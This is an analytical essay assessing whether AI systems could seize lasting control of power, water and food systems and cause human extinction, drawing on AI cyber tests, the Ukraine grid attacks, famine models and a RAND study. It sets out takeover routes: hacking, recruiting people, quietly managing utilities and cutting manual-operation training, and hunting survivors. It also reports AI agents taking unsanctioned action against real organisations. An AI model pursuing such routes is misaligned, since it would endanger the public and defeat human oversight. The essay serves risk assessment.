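The two successful models worked without human help. According to AISI, they formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI said it had not seen models do this in earlier tests. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network to withstand AI models for much longer.

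The test was easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model extra access. In a real company, staff might notice an intruder during the 15 hours a typical run took. It is also unclear how often the models would have succeeded without the extra access.

AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public could do with the released versions. This limitation matters less for the threshold argument, which is about AI systems acting against people's wishes. Safeguards that stop a model from helping a criminal might not stop it from pursuing its own goals.

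Attackers are already using AI against real organisations. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. They exploit familiar weaknesses, but AI lets attackers work faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* forecast AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years. These warnings concern human attackers who use AI as a tool, but an AI system acting on its own could exploit the same weaknesses, which many organisations have left open for years.

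### From company networks to physical equipment

Zero Energy simulates a company's computer network, which AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) calls an "enterprise network". The result does not show that the models could take over pumps, turbines or hospital equipment, or keep control once the owners responded. Someone who breaks into an electricity company's office computers still has to reach the machinery, understand it, and stop engineers from operating it by hand.

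An updated version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to succeed against Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. But AISI said earlier in 2026 that its test networks lacked the active defenders and defensive tools that a well-protected real network would have.

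Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of how well AI models can attack real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

Variety has also protected industrial equipment from attack. Power stations and waterworks use specialised machines, often decades old, and an attacker who has learned to manipulate one plant may have to start again at the next. Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, reports that the expertise and effort required for such attacks have long discouraged hackers, and that AI is now lowering this barrier. A model that can read every manual and persist at tedious work would lower it further. But it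 might still need to experiment on the actual equipment, where mistakes could alert the operators.

Some control networks have no connection to the outside world, so an attacker needs a person or a device to carry malicious code into them. Companies often weaken this protection by adding connections for maintenance and monitoring. But if a network is truly isolated, an AI system cannot get in through hacking skill alone.

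Manual operation can restore services after an attack has succeeded. On 23 December 2015, attackers who had spent months inside the networks of three Ukrainian electricity companies cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. A second attack, on 17 December 2016, cut off roughly a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for about an hour. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks.

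In each case, skilled, state-backed attackers had access for months but caused at most a few hours of disruption and never gained lasting control. The second attack might have been much worse. Analysts at Dragos later concluded that the attackers had meant to cause physical damage but had made mistakes. Some large equipment takes years to replace, so such damage can prolong a blackout even after the attackers have lost all access.

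Ukraine's engineers were also used to working by hand, and their equipment allowed it. More automated companies might not cope so well. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report from the OT Cyber Coalition that calls for more spending on resilience, cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*. "Fully" is a demanding standard, since a water company that could run only half its pumps by hand would not meet it but could still supply its customers with enough drinking water.

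The attackers in Ukraine hit a few companies once, but many copies of an AI model could attack hundreds at the same time and attack again whenever engineers restored the supply. Lasting control would depend on whether the attacks could outpace repairs, which none of these tests has measured.

### Military cyber agents

Dubber and Lazar argue that armed forces might build an attacker of this kind themselves. They call it a military AI cyber agent, a fully autonomous system that plans and carries out cyber operations. They criticise AI safety researchers for being vague about how a system that escaped control would do large-scale damage, and military ethicists for focusing on physical weapons. They liken a rogue drone to an industrial accident because it soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, whereas software needs neither and can copy itself.

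They see two reasons why states would aim such agents at electricity, fuel and water. Threatening these services is a way to coerce an enemy. An agent could also serve as a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed the government or cut the country off from the internet. This might appeal to smaller states that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Competition would push states to deploy the agents before testing them properly. If one escaped, it could spread across many machines, and defenders would have to find every copy to be sure it was gone.

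When Dubber and Lazar wrote in 2025, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent. They thought AI systems were weakest at deciding for themselves how to complete a long operation. The Zero Energy results suggest that AI systems have since become considerably better at this, at least on networks without active defenders.

Dubber and Lazar answer three objections:

- **Autonomous agents are too fragile.** They reply that computer networks are easier to interpret than a battlefield, because traffic follows fixed rules. In 2017 two simple computer worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, spread around the world and did more than $14 billion of damage without any ability to adapt.
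- **Defenders would notice such large programs being copied.** They point to past breaches in which thieves moved hundreds of gigabytes of data without timely detection.
- **States could ban the agents.** They reply that cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny, that inspectors could hardly verify a ban, and that leaked code spreads in a way that nuclear material does not.

The reply about fragility is only partly convincing. The worms show that simple software can do a lot of damage, but the damage was temporary and no one used them to control anything afterwards. Dubber and Lazar also acknowledge that a model split across many distant machines would run slowly and unreliably, but they think this is an engineering problem that well-funded states could solve within a few years.

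Dubber and Lazar's conclusion is also weaker than the threshold argument requires. They define a catastrophe as an event with enormous losses, and put at the lower end of the scale the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people, far fewer than the ten million deaths in Sotala's definition. An agent that nobody could remove from the internet would be a lasting danger, but it would not necessarily have lasting control of the power supply. Operators could disconnect their equipment and run it by hand, and Dubber and Lazar recommend preparing for this with separate networks, manual overrides and paper records. They add that security guidance has long recommended such measures, but that operators often neglect them because of the cost.

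### AI works through people

An AI system could persuade or pay people to do what it cannot do through a computer. A person can walk into a building, connect a device or sign an order, so people could get around a control network's isolation from other networks. The AI system would need a way to communicate with people who have the right access, and something to offer them. They wouldn't necessarily know whom they were working for or what their separate tasks would accomplish together.

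Critch and Krueger note that persuasion has changed the course of politics, but the experimental evidence about AI is more modest. In December 2025, *Science* published an AISI study of how conversational AI persuades people. Influencing opinions in an experiment is much easier than getting an engineer to betray an employer.

During a cyber test in 2026, AISI found that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" without being told to. AISI later examined why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack on a target through its suppliers). The incident shows that agents can affect people and organisations outside a test, but it doesn't show that they can recruit people who run essential services.

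Ordinary safeguards against corrupt employees would also work against an AI system's recruits. Companies vet staff, banks check unusual payments, and some critical actions need two people's approval. Each extra recruit might also become suspicious or confess.

Keeping control through people would be harder than gaining access through them. One persuaded employee might be enough to cause a disruption, but to keep exclusive control of a country's water supply, an AI system might need thousands of people to cooperate for months, including guards, engineers and officials. These people and their families would need water too, so most would have a strong reason to stop cooperating once they understood what was happening, unless the AI system could protect them or threaten them with something worse.

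### AI owns or manages companies

If an AI system owned or managed a utility, it could legally give orders to the staff, who would have no reason to treat it as an intruder. It would need money, the ability to run the business, and either legal standing or people willing to act on its behalf.

The law is currently an obstacle. AI systems cannot own property in their own name. Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, allows only humans to serve as company directors, and British law requires every company to have at least one human director. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued that a person could get around such rules by setting up a limited liability company, binding it to follow a program's decisions and then leaving it with no human members. Critics doubt that courts would accept this.

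Even full legal ownership might not give an AI system lasting control. A company's ownership of a power station depends on courts and police enforcing its claim. Governments can revoke a utility's licence, freeze its accounts or take it over, and many already own their countries' water and power systems. Ownership would protect an AI system only while governments were unwilling or unable to act against it.

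Management is probably the more realistic form of this route, because it needs no change in the law. Human directors could keep their titles while approving whatever an AI system recommended. One idea the STAMP/STPA study reviews is "control inversion", in which AI comes to control the people who are supposed to control it. Directors might allow this because the AI system's decisions had usually been better than their own.

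An AI manager could also weaken the protections against the other routes. An AI system running a water company could choose the company's software, staff and security budget. It could stop training staff to run the pumps by hand and justify the decision as a way to save money.

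## How many people would die, and would anyone survive?

If AI systems gained lasting control of what people need to live, the threshold argument would still require two more steps. The first, Lethality, goes from control to the deaths of most people. The second, Finality, goes from those deaths to extinction or permanent displacement. Blackouts and models of famine suggest that a long enough failure of supply could kill billions, but killing everyone would be far harder.

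No disaster in recent history has reached the scale that Lethality requires. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population. Researchers therefore have to extrapolate from smaller disasters or rely on models.

### How deadly is a blackout?

At about 12:30 pm on 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their electricity within seconds. Trains stopped, phone networks failed and many shops could take only cash. Operators restarted the grid using hydroelectric plants and power from France and Morocco. Portugal's network was running again around midnight and Spain's by about 4 am. Officials linked fewer than a dozen deaths to the blackout, in a population of nearly 60 million.

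Recovery was quick because most of the equipment was intact, neighbouring countries had power to spare, and nobody was trying to prevent it. In a worldwide failure, no neighbouring country could help, and an AI system with lasting control of the grid could prevent a restart.

Puerto Rico had a much longer blackout after Hurricane Maria knocked out the island's whole grid in September 2017. The last customers waited about eleven months for power. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 more deaths than normal by the following February, or about one person in 1,100. The storm itself caused some of these deaths. But ships and aircraft kept bringing food, fuel and medicine, so Puerto Rico shows what a long blackout does to a place that still has outside help.

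The best-known estimate for a country without such help, that 90% of Americans would die within a year, goes back to a congressional hearing in July 2008. Representative Roscoe Bartlett described the plot of a forthcoming novel, *One Second After*, in which an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion wrecks the country's electronics and most of the population dies. He asked whether this was realistic. William Graham, who chaired a government commission on such attacks, replied that the 90% figure was in the correct range. He reasoned that about 30 million people, a tenth of the population at the time, could probably survive in a basically rural economy.

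This was an informed guess, not based on a model of deaths, and it could be wrong in either direction. The United States did have about 31 million people in 1860, but its land could have fed more. The population was growing fast, and settlers had yet to plough much of the Midwest. On the other hand, Americans in 1860 had horses, hand tools and the skills to use them, which few Americans have today.

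Critics of the claim have mostly disputed whether such a blackout would happen at all. The Electric Power Research Institute, which the electricity industry funds, concluded in 2019 that a single high-altitude explosion could black out a region but not the whole country. That finding matters less for the threshold argument, because AI systems that controlled the grid could keep the power off without destroying the grid.

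### Losing industry everywhere

Without electricity, factories would stop making fertiliser, pesticides and fuel, and harvests would shrink. Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues estimated the losses in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2023). They fitted a statistical model to global maps of crop yields, fertiliser, irrigation, pesticides, machinery, climate and soil, then set the farming inputs to the levels farmers would have if the world's electricity failed.

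In the first year, farmers would have enough fuel for their machines but only about a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticides, and electric irrigation pumps would stop. After that, the stocks would be gone and farmers would depend on draught animals, manure and their own labour.

| Crop | Fall in yield in the first year | Fall once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
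| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

These four crops provide more than half the calories people eat. The losses would be greatest where farming is most industrialised, reaching 75% in parts of Central Europe, while much of Africa would lose far less. The first year would therefore be very important, because people could use it to build carts and tools, change their crops and learn older farming methods.

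Moersdorf and colleagues think the real losses would probably be larger. They had no suitable data on seeds, for example, and most maize grows from hybrid seed that farmers buy each season from specialised companies. An earlier estimate, based on pre-industrial yields, put the loss at 60%. The model also produces some odd results, such as higher rice yields without pesticides.

Losing medicines would kill people sooner, but far fewer of them. Roughly nine million people have type 1 diabetes and would die within days or weeks without insulin. About 30 million take drugs for HIV, and many of them would die over the following years. Together, the two groups make up about half a percent of humanity. Losing these medicines would be a catastrophe by Sotala's standard of ten million deaths, but it would not come close to killing most people.

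The world's population in 1800 is a rough check on how many people could live without modern industry. About a billion people were alive then, before power grids or synthetic fertiliser. If the same number survived today, 88% of the population would die. Farmers now have more cropland and better crop varieties than in 1800, so the world could perhaps support more people. But the population could fall well below the level the land could support, because people would have to change their whole way of life while they were starving.

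### From lost harvests to deaths

Researchers have put the most effort into estimating deaths from lost harvests in the case of nuclear war. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it could block sunlight and cool the Earth for about a decade. In 2022 climate and food scientists combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would run out of food. They assumed that countries would stop trading food and would use up their stocks in the first year. They used the 2010 population of about 6.7 billion.

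| Soot in the upper atmosphere | Weapons used on cities | People killed directly | People without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 | 27 million | 255 million (4%) |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion (37%) |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion (80%) |

The first two rows represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the last row represents a war between Russia and the United States and its allies. In the largest war, hunger would threaten about fifteen times as many people as the explosions would kill. Hardly any country could feed its people, though Australia and New Zealand would do much better than most.

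The death toll depends heavily on what people do. In the middle scenario, everyone could have enough to eat if people ate the grain they now feed to livestock, wasted nothing and shared food equally around the world. The models leave out some emergency foods, such as seaweed, that could reduce deaths, but also shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would increase them.

Scientists also disagree about the soot. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, traces the effects from explosions through fires, smoke and climate to food and society, with each step adding uncertainty to the final result. According to the review, countries are more likely to use about half their weapons than all of them, which some earlier studies had assumed. That may not apply to an AI system trying to kill as many people as possible.

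According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), researchers largely agree that a lot of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the whole planet, but they disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would put there. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while those at the American nuclear weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. Ross argues that the laboratories have an institutional interest in the answer, although the uncertainties are real. A United Nations panel is due to report on the question in 2027.

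The famine models also help to interpret the loss of industry, even though it would not involve soot. In their middle scenario, the world's crops provide up to 50% fewer calories, which is close to the loss of yield that Moersdorf and colleagues predict without industry. If food trade also stopped, a loss this large might leave about a third of humanity, or billions of people, without food.

To kill most people, the failure would probably also have to stop food and clean water from reaching them. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that farmers could still get supplies and some food would still reach consumers. That might not hold if AI systems controlled transport, fuel and water as well as electricity. A failure could therefore plausibly kill most people if it were worldwide, covered several systems and lasted for years. The evidence for this is much weaker if the failure is regional, or if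 people can repair the damage within months.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Even the worst famine in these models would leave more than a billion people alive. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND examined whether AI could cause human extinction.

Vermeer described the project in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team began with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity," because people seemed too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. The researchers then tried to disprove it using three threats that people often regard as existential: nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. A scenario counted only if everyone died, so a global catastrophe or the collapse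 of society was not enough.

The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it somehow launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. There are too few to strike everyone directly or to make all farmland dangerously radioactive. The fires would also produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. Some people would probably survive the cold and hunger that followed.

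Vermeer's article calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat. The report was more guarded, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), a news article that quotes it at length. The team could not determine whether pathogens were likely to cause extinction, but could not rule it out. The main obstacle to extinction was that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, and something would then have to reach and kill them too.

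The team thought people could adapt if ordinary climate change accelerated, moving towards the poles if necessary. But some gases are far more powerful at trapping heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes each year, could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The report called this a true extinction threat and a potential disproof of the hypothesis, but said AI's part in it was unclear. An AI system would have to organise production on an industrial scale and hide it from the people who monitor the atmosphere.

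In the team's judgement, none of the three could cause extinction by accident. An AI system would need four things:

1. The objective of causing human extinction.
2. Control of the physical systems that create the threat.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough.
4. The ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

The team concluded that an attempt would fail if any one of these were missing. Three correspond closely to the threshold argument's premises, the first to a strong form of Use, the second to Control and the fourth to Independence. The third would help an AI system gain control and prevent a rescue. The fourth is on the list because a collapse would leave survivors, and an AI system that had stopped working could not pursue them. RAND's analysis therefore implies that a direct attempt at extinction would require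 Independence.

The study is the most careful test of Finality so far, but it did not separately examine the loss of food, water and electricity, which is the threshold argument's main concern. The word "conclusively" also made the hypothesis hard to disprove, since a scenario could be quite credible without being conclusive.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on these risks, raised a broader objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It saw no reason why an advanced AI system would limit itself to the three methods RAND examined. Human researchers cannot list everything that something much more intelligent might think of. The objection is fair in that failing to find a method does not prove that none exists, but it gives no evidence that one does. Any unknown method would still have to reach people on remote islands and in sealed shelters.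 One reader of the post similarly suggested that the first step should be to give an example of a strategy RAND had missed.

### The arithmetic of survival

The number of survivors is the population multiplied by the share that does not die. For today's population of roughly 8.2 billion, it falls like this:

| Share killed | Survivors | How many survive |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 820 million | 1 in 10 |
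| 99% | 82 million | 1 in 100 |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 820,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 99.99995% | About 4,100 | 1 in 2 million |

If only 4,000 of the world's 8.2 billion people survived, the death rate would be about 99.99995%. A catastrophe that killed all but one person in ten thousand would leave about 820,000 survivors, some two hundred times as many.

Several disasters in succession could reach these rates even if no single one were that deadly. RAND's team noted that a capable attacker might combine methods for this reason. If two disasters each killed 99% of people at random, they would leave 820,000 survivors, as many as a single disaster that killed 99.99%. This calculation assumes that surviving the first disaster doesn't change a person's chance of surviving the second. But hunger and weakness after the first might lower that chance. It might also be higher,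 if the survivors were the people who lived furthest from danger.

Survival might be harder than the table suggests if the survivors were scattered. Suppose one person in ten thousand survived at random, leaving 820,000 people worldwide. Greater Tokyo, with about 37 million people, would have about 3,700 survivors, Iceland would have about 39, and a town of 20,000 would have two. Many survivors would be children or old people, and many would never find anyone else, so the 820,000 would not be a single population in practice.

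But disasters do not kill at random, and this can make extinction harder to cause than it appears from the table. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, the governor of American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine, and the territory recorded no influenza deaths. Nearby Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people. In American Samoa, whole families and villages survived together, with their homes, boats and gardens. A few thousand people in such a community would have far better prospects than many times that number of strangers scattered across ruined cities.

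The last survivors would also tend to be the hardest to reach. A single cause that spread through trade, travel or power networks might kill the first 99.99% of people. It would miss the rest, often because they had no connection to those networks. Many people who live by fishing, herding or small-scale farming need little from the electricity grid, so an AI system could not kill them by turning it off. An attacker would need another method for them, perhaps a different one for each group.

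### How few people would be enough?

Biologists call the smallest population likely to last for a long time the minimum viable population. Estimates depend on the chosen probability and period of survival, such as a 99% chance of lasting forty generations. In a very small population, relatives have children together, which brings out harmful inherited conditions. Bad luck can also leave too few women of childbearing age, and one storm or epidemic can kill everyone.

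A traditional rule of thumb is that a species needs at least 50 breeding individuals to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term, and 500 to keep enough genetic variety to adapt over the long term. Traill, Bradshaw and Brook (2007) reviewed published estimates for 212 species and found a median minimum viable population of 4,169. Vermeer gives a similar figure for humans in Scientific American, writing that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species.

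These numbers are only a rough guide for humans, because the estimates differ greatly between species and people can do things other animals cannot, such as storing food, nursing the sick and deliberately choosing partners from outside the family. The Aboriginal people of Tasmania, whose numbers historians usually put at several thousand, lived cut off from the Australian mainland for around 10,000 years. In 1790 fewer than thirty people, mutineers from HMS *Bounty* and Polynesians who came with them, settled on Pitcairn Island. Most of the men soon killed one another, yet the island had nearly 200 people by 1856.

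Other small groups have disappeared. Norse settlers lived in Greenland for more than four centuries, with a population of perhaps 2,000, and were gone by about 1500. Polynesians lived on Pitcairn long before the mutineers arrived, but they died out or left, probably after losing the trade they relied on with larger islands. A group large enough to avoid inbreeding may still be unable to feed itself or replace its tools once its trading partners are gone.

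A group that falls below the minimum does not die out immediately. If the last people on Earth could no longer have children, they might still live for decades. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish falling below the minimum from completed extinction, because inferring that one leads to the other requires further assumptions about biology and technology.

### Could the survivors recover?

In a 2020 essay, Luisa Rodriguez examined whether a collapse would lead directly to human extinction within decades. She considered catastrophes that killed 50%, 90% or 99.99% of the population, the worst of which also destroyed infrastructure and changed the climate. She judged extinction unlikely even in the worst case. Survivors would inherit supplies meant for far more people, which would give them time to learn how to produce their own. They would also be spread across many environments, so a danger that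 destroyed one group might spare another.

The first reason depends on how everyone else died. Moersdorf and colleagues note that the world's food reserves usually last four to seven months. If a sudden disaster killed 99.99% of people and left the stores untouched, they could feed the survivors for more than 3,000 years. Most of the food would spoil long before then, but the survivors could live on it for several seasons. But after a famine, the stores would be empty.

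The second reason is that many groups with very poor odds of lasting can together give the species good odds. If a hundred separate groups each had only a 5% chance, and their fates were independent, the chance that all of them would fail would be 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. The calculation fails if one cause threatens all the groups together, as a long volcanic winter or an AI system looking for them might.

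If survivors learned to feed themselves and their numbers grew by 1% a year, 820,000 people would become 8.2 billion in about 930 years, and 4,000 people would take about 1,460. Before the industrial age, populations mostly grew far more slowly. At 0.1% a year, the same recoveries would take about 9,200 and 14,500 years. Both of these periods are longer than recorded history, but much shorter than the some 300,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed.

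Rebuilding industry is less certain than rebuilding the population. People in several parts of the world invented farming independently, but the industrial revolution began only once. Survivors would have books, scrap metal and domesticated crops that the first farmers lacked, but earlier generations would have already taken much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach. If industry never returned, the collapse might count as irreversible even with millions of people alive.

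### Direct and indirect extinction

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the ways a global catastrophe could cause extinction into two groups. In direct extinction, the catastrophe itself kills everyone. It might be present everywhere, spread from person to person until it reached everyone, or involve an agent that deliberately sought out survivors. In indirect extinction, some people survive the catastrophe but later die out because they can't live in the environment it leaves behind or have lost abilities they need to survive.

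RAND's three cases mostly concern direct extinction, but its report, as quoted by The Sociable, also warns that a viable population might still face a high risk of extinction because it would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe." A drought that kills a few thousand people today could kill everyone if only a few thousand were left.

Natural causes alone would probably not wipe out the survivors quickly. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the long history of *Homo sapiens* to estimate how likely natural causes are to end the species. They found that the chance in any one year is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. At a rate of 1 in 87,000, the risk would be less than 2% over 1,460 years of recovery and about 15% over 14,500 years. For most of the history behind these figures, people were few and had no modern technology.

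The comparison may be too comforting. Most survivors of a modern collapse would lack the skills early humans grew up with, such as how to hunt, gather and make tools where they lived. They might also face hazards that early humans did not, such as a persistent engineered disease or a damaged climate. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that any case for extinction has to explain both why people would not stop the disaster and why they would fail to adapt to it. Hardly anyone has explained this in detail for indirect extinction.

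Unlike an asteroid and most other causes of catastrophe, an AI system could seek out survivors. If it was still running and had a reason to kill everyone, it could search for years after the collapse. It would need sensors, vehicles and weapons, along with the energy and spare parts to keep them working across the whole planet. Whether an AI system would have a reason to kill everyone is a separate question, but if it did, the number of people who survived the first months would matter much less.

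### Survivors without control

Finality is also satisfied if some people survive but never regain control of their future, and this may take much less killing.

The Existential Risk Observatory argues that those who seize power rarely kill everyone they want to rule. German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam in May 1940, killing about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered soon afterwards. The Observatory calculates that killing about 0.01% of the population was enough to bring about the surrender. Once an AI system was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and at any pace, if that were its goal.

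The percentage is weaker evidence than it seems. The bombing made the Dutch surrender because the German army had already invaded, killed many of their soldiers and threatened to bomb another city. The occupation lasted only five years because armies from other countries defeated Germany. The example supports the claim that control can be gained by killing relatively few people, but not the claim that it would last.

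A worldwide takeover would differ because no outside power would be left to liberate the survivors. They would have to free themselves, and a population of 820,000 is only about the size of a single large city. If AI systems held the best farmland, the mines, the power stations and the remaining factories, people would have to rebuild with whatever was left. They might live in peace for generations and still be unable to grow beyond what the systems allowed.

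A population large enough to last indefinitely when left alone can still be far too small to defend itself against a more powerful newcomer. Aboriginal Tasmanians had survived thousands of years of isolation before British colonists arrived in 1803. Within about thirty years, violence, disease and removal from the land had reduced their population to a few hundred. Their descendants live in Tasmania today but don't control the island as their ancestors did.

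Keeping the survivors from regaining control would also take less effort than killing them all, because an AI system could ignore small groups and respond only when one grew large enough to be a threat. Farms, roads and factories are hard to hide, so a society would become easier to notice as it grew more powerful. The remoteness that protects people from extinction would therefore do little to help them regain control.

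The displacement would last only as long as the AI systems kept working. If they broke down after thirty years because nobody was making new chips, the survivors could come out of hiding and rebuild on unused land.

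## Could AI systems keep going without people?

### What keeps AI running

Today's AI systems would not last long without people. They run on chips in data centres, which need constant electricity and cooling, and people do nearly all the physical work of supplying both. If everyone died tonight, power stations would shut down as fuel ran out or faults went unrepaired, and most data centres would probably lose power within days. A data centre with its own solar panels and batteries might last longer, until a pump or cable failed.

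The International Energy Agency counted 76 million energy workers worldwide in 2024. About 22.6 million worked in electricity, according to Power Peak Digest. More than half of all energy workers have applied technical jobs, such as electrician, pipefitter or power-line worker, compared with a quarter of workers in the wider economy. The agency found that AI does little to reduce the need for these technical workers, because their work is mostly manual. Nobody can wire or cool a data centre without electricians, pipefitters and welders either, according to *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, published by the American think tank CSIS.

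Chips eventually fail, and replacing them takes a much longer chain of work. Miners dig up very pure quartz, factories turn it into silicon wafers, and chip factories print circuits on the wafers with lithography machines. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, employs more than 90,000 people, according to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year*. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Both companies rely on many suppliers, whose staff need food, roads and hospitals.

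### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, has proposed the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI that could do all of this itself. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines it as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power supply and robots they need, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every person suddenly died.

Without people, AI systems would have to repair and eventually replace everything they ran on. They could at first multiply by making their software more efficient and fitting more copies on the same chips, but in the end they would need more mines, chip factories and power stations. They would also have to cope with shortages, pollution from their own industry and rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

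The definition depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. An AI system might be able to run a power station with robots, but if people still did that work, there might be too few robots to take over when the people died. Cotra expects this gap to last no more than a couple of years, because AI companies are lightly regulated and already automate as much of their own work as they can. She also expects a period in which people still do odd jobs along the chain and nobody is sure whether AI systems could replace them.

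An AI system could satisfy the Independence premise without being able to copy itself indefinitely. If it only had to outlast the human survivors of a catastrophe, it could perhaps run for decades on existing equipment and stored spare parts, without mining new materials.

In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra set out a scale based on what would happen to an industry's output if people stopped working in it:

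- Adequacy is the point at which machines can produce anything at all by themselves. Farming has not reached it. Without machines, harvests would fall by well over 90%, but without people, the machines would sit idle and harvests would fall by 100%.
- Parity is the point at which losing the AI systems would slow an industry down more than losing the people. In AI research, people might still be better at many tasks, but the AI systems' contribution as a whole would matter more.
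- Supremacy is the point at which output would rise if people left. Chess is already there, because a computer alone wins more games per dollar than a computer with a human partner.

Self-sufficient AI roughly corresponds to adequacy in AI production, which covers the whole chain from mines to data centres. Cotra expects AI research to advance first, reaching adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems could learn physical skills from much less data than today's systems need. After that, she thinks, self-sufficiency would mainly require building enough robots and other machines and putting AI to work in enough places.

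### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years, and more likely than not will within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it will never happen. The two explain their reasons in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 magazine debate. They agree that robots with arms and legs already exist and are not yet very useful, but they disagree about why.

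Cotra thinks the main problem is the robots' brains. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough, especially their hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. Robots can dance, but they struggle to pick things up without crushing them.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that robots' bodies are not what holds automation back. People have used remote-controlled manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with a two-fingered hook that has no sense of touch. Much of today's work requires dexterity only because people designed it for workers with hands. Lee concedes part of this, saying that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

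Lee's point about repairs is harder to answer. A human body can work for decades and heal from cuts, but a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. About six years before the debate, Lee wrote that Starship's delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, and Lee suspects that maintenance costs are part of the reason.

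Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. But if it broke beyond repair after one week, it would have saved only about $5,000. The calculation therefore holds only if robots are durable, which Lee doubts.

If people were gone, robots would no longer have to be profitable, but repairs would still require parts and labour. Suppose an AI system relied on 100 million robots and each needed one new motor a week. The robots would have to make, deliver and fit 5.2 billion motors a year, on top of their other work.

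Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough. He argues that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as the settings that keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these tasks because automating them is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by reading and experimenting.

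Lee's imaginary newcomers have to start without any help, but AI systems might work beside human experts for years before anything went wrong. Lost know-how would therefore be a smaller obstacle for a system that had prepared for a world without people. It would be a larger obstacle if the deaths were a side effect that no system had prepared for.

### Would companies automate the last few tasks?

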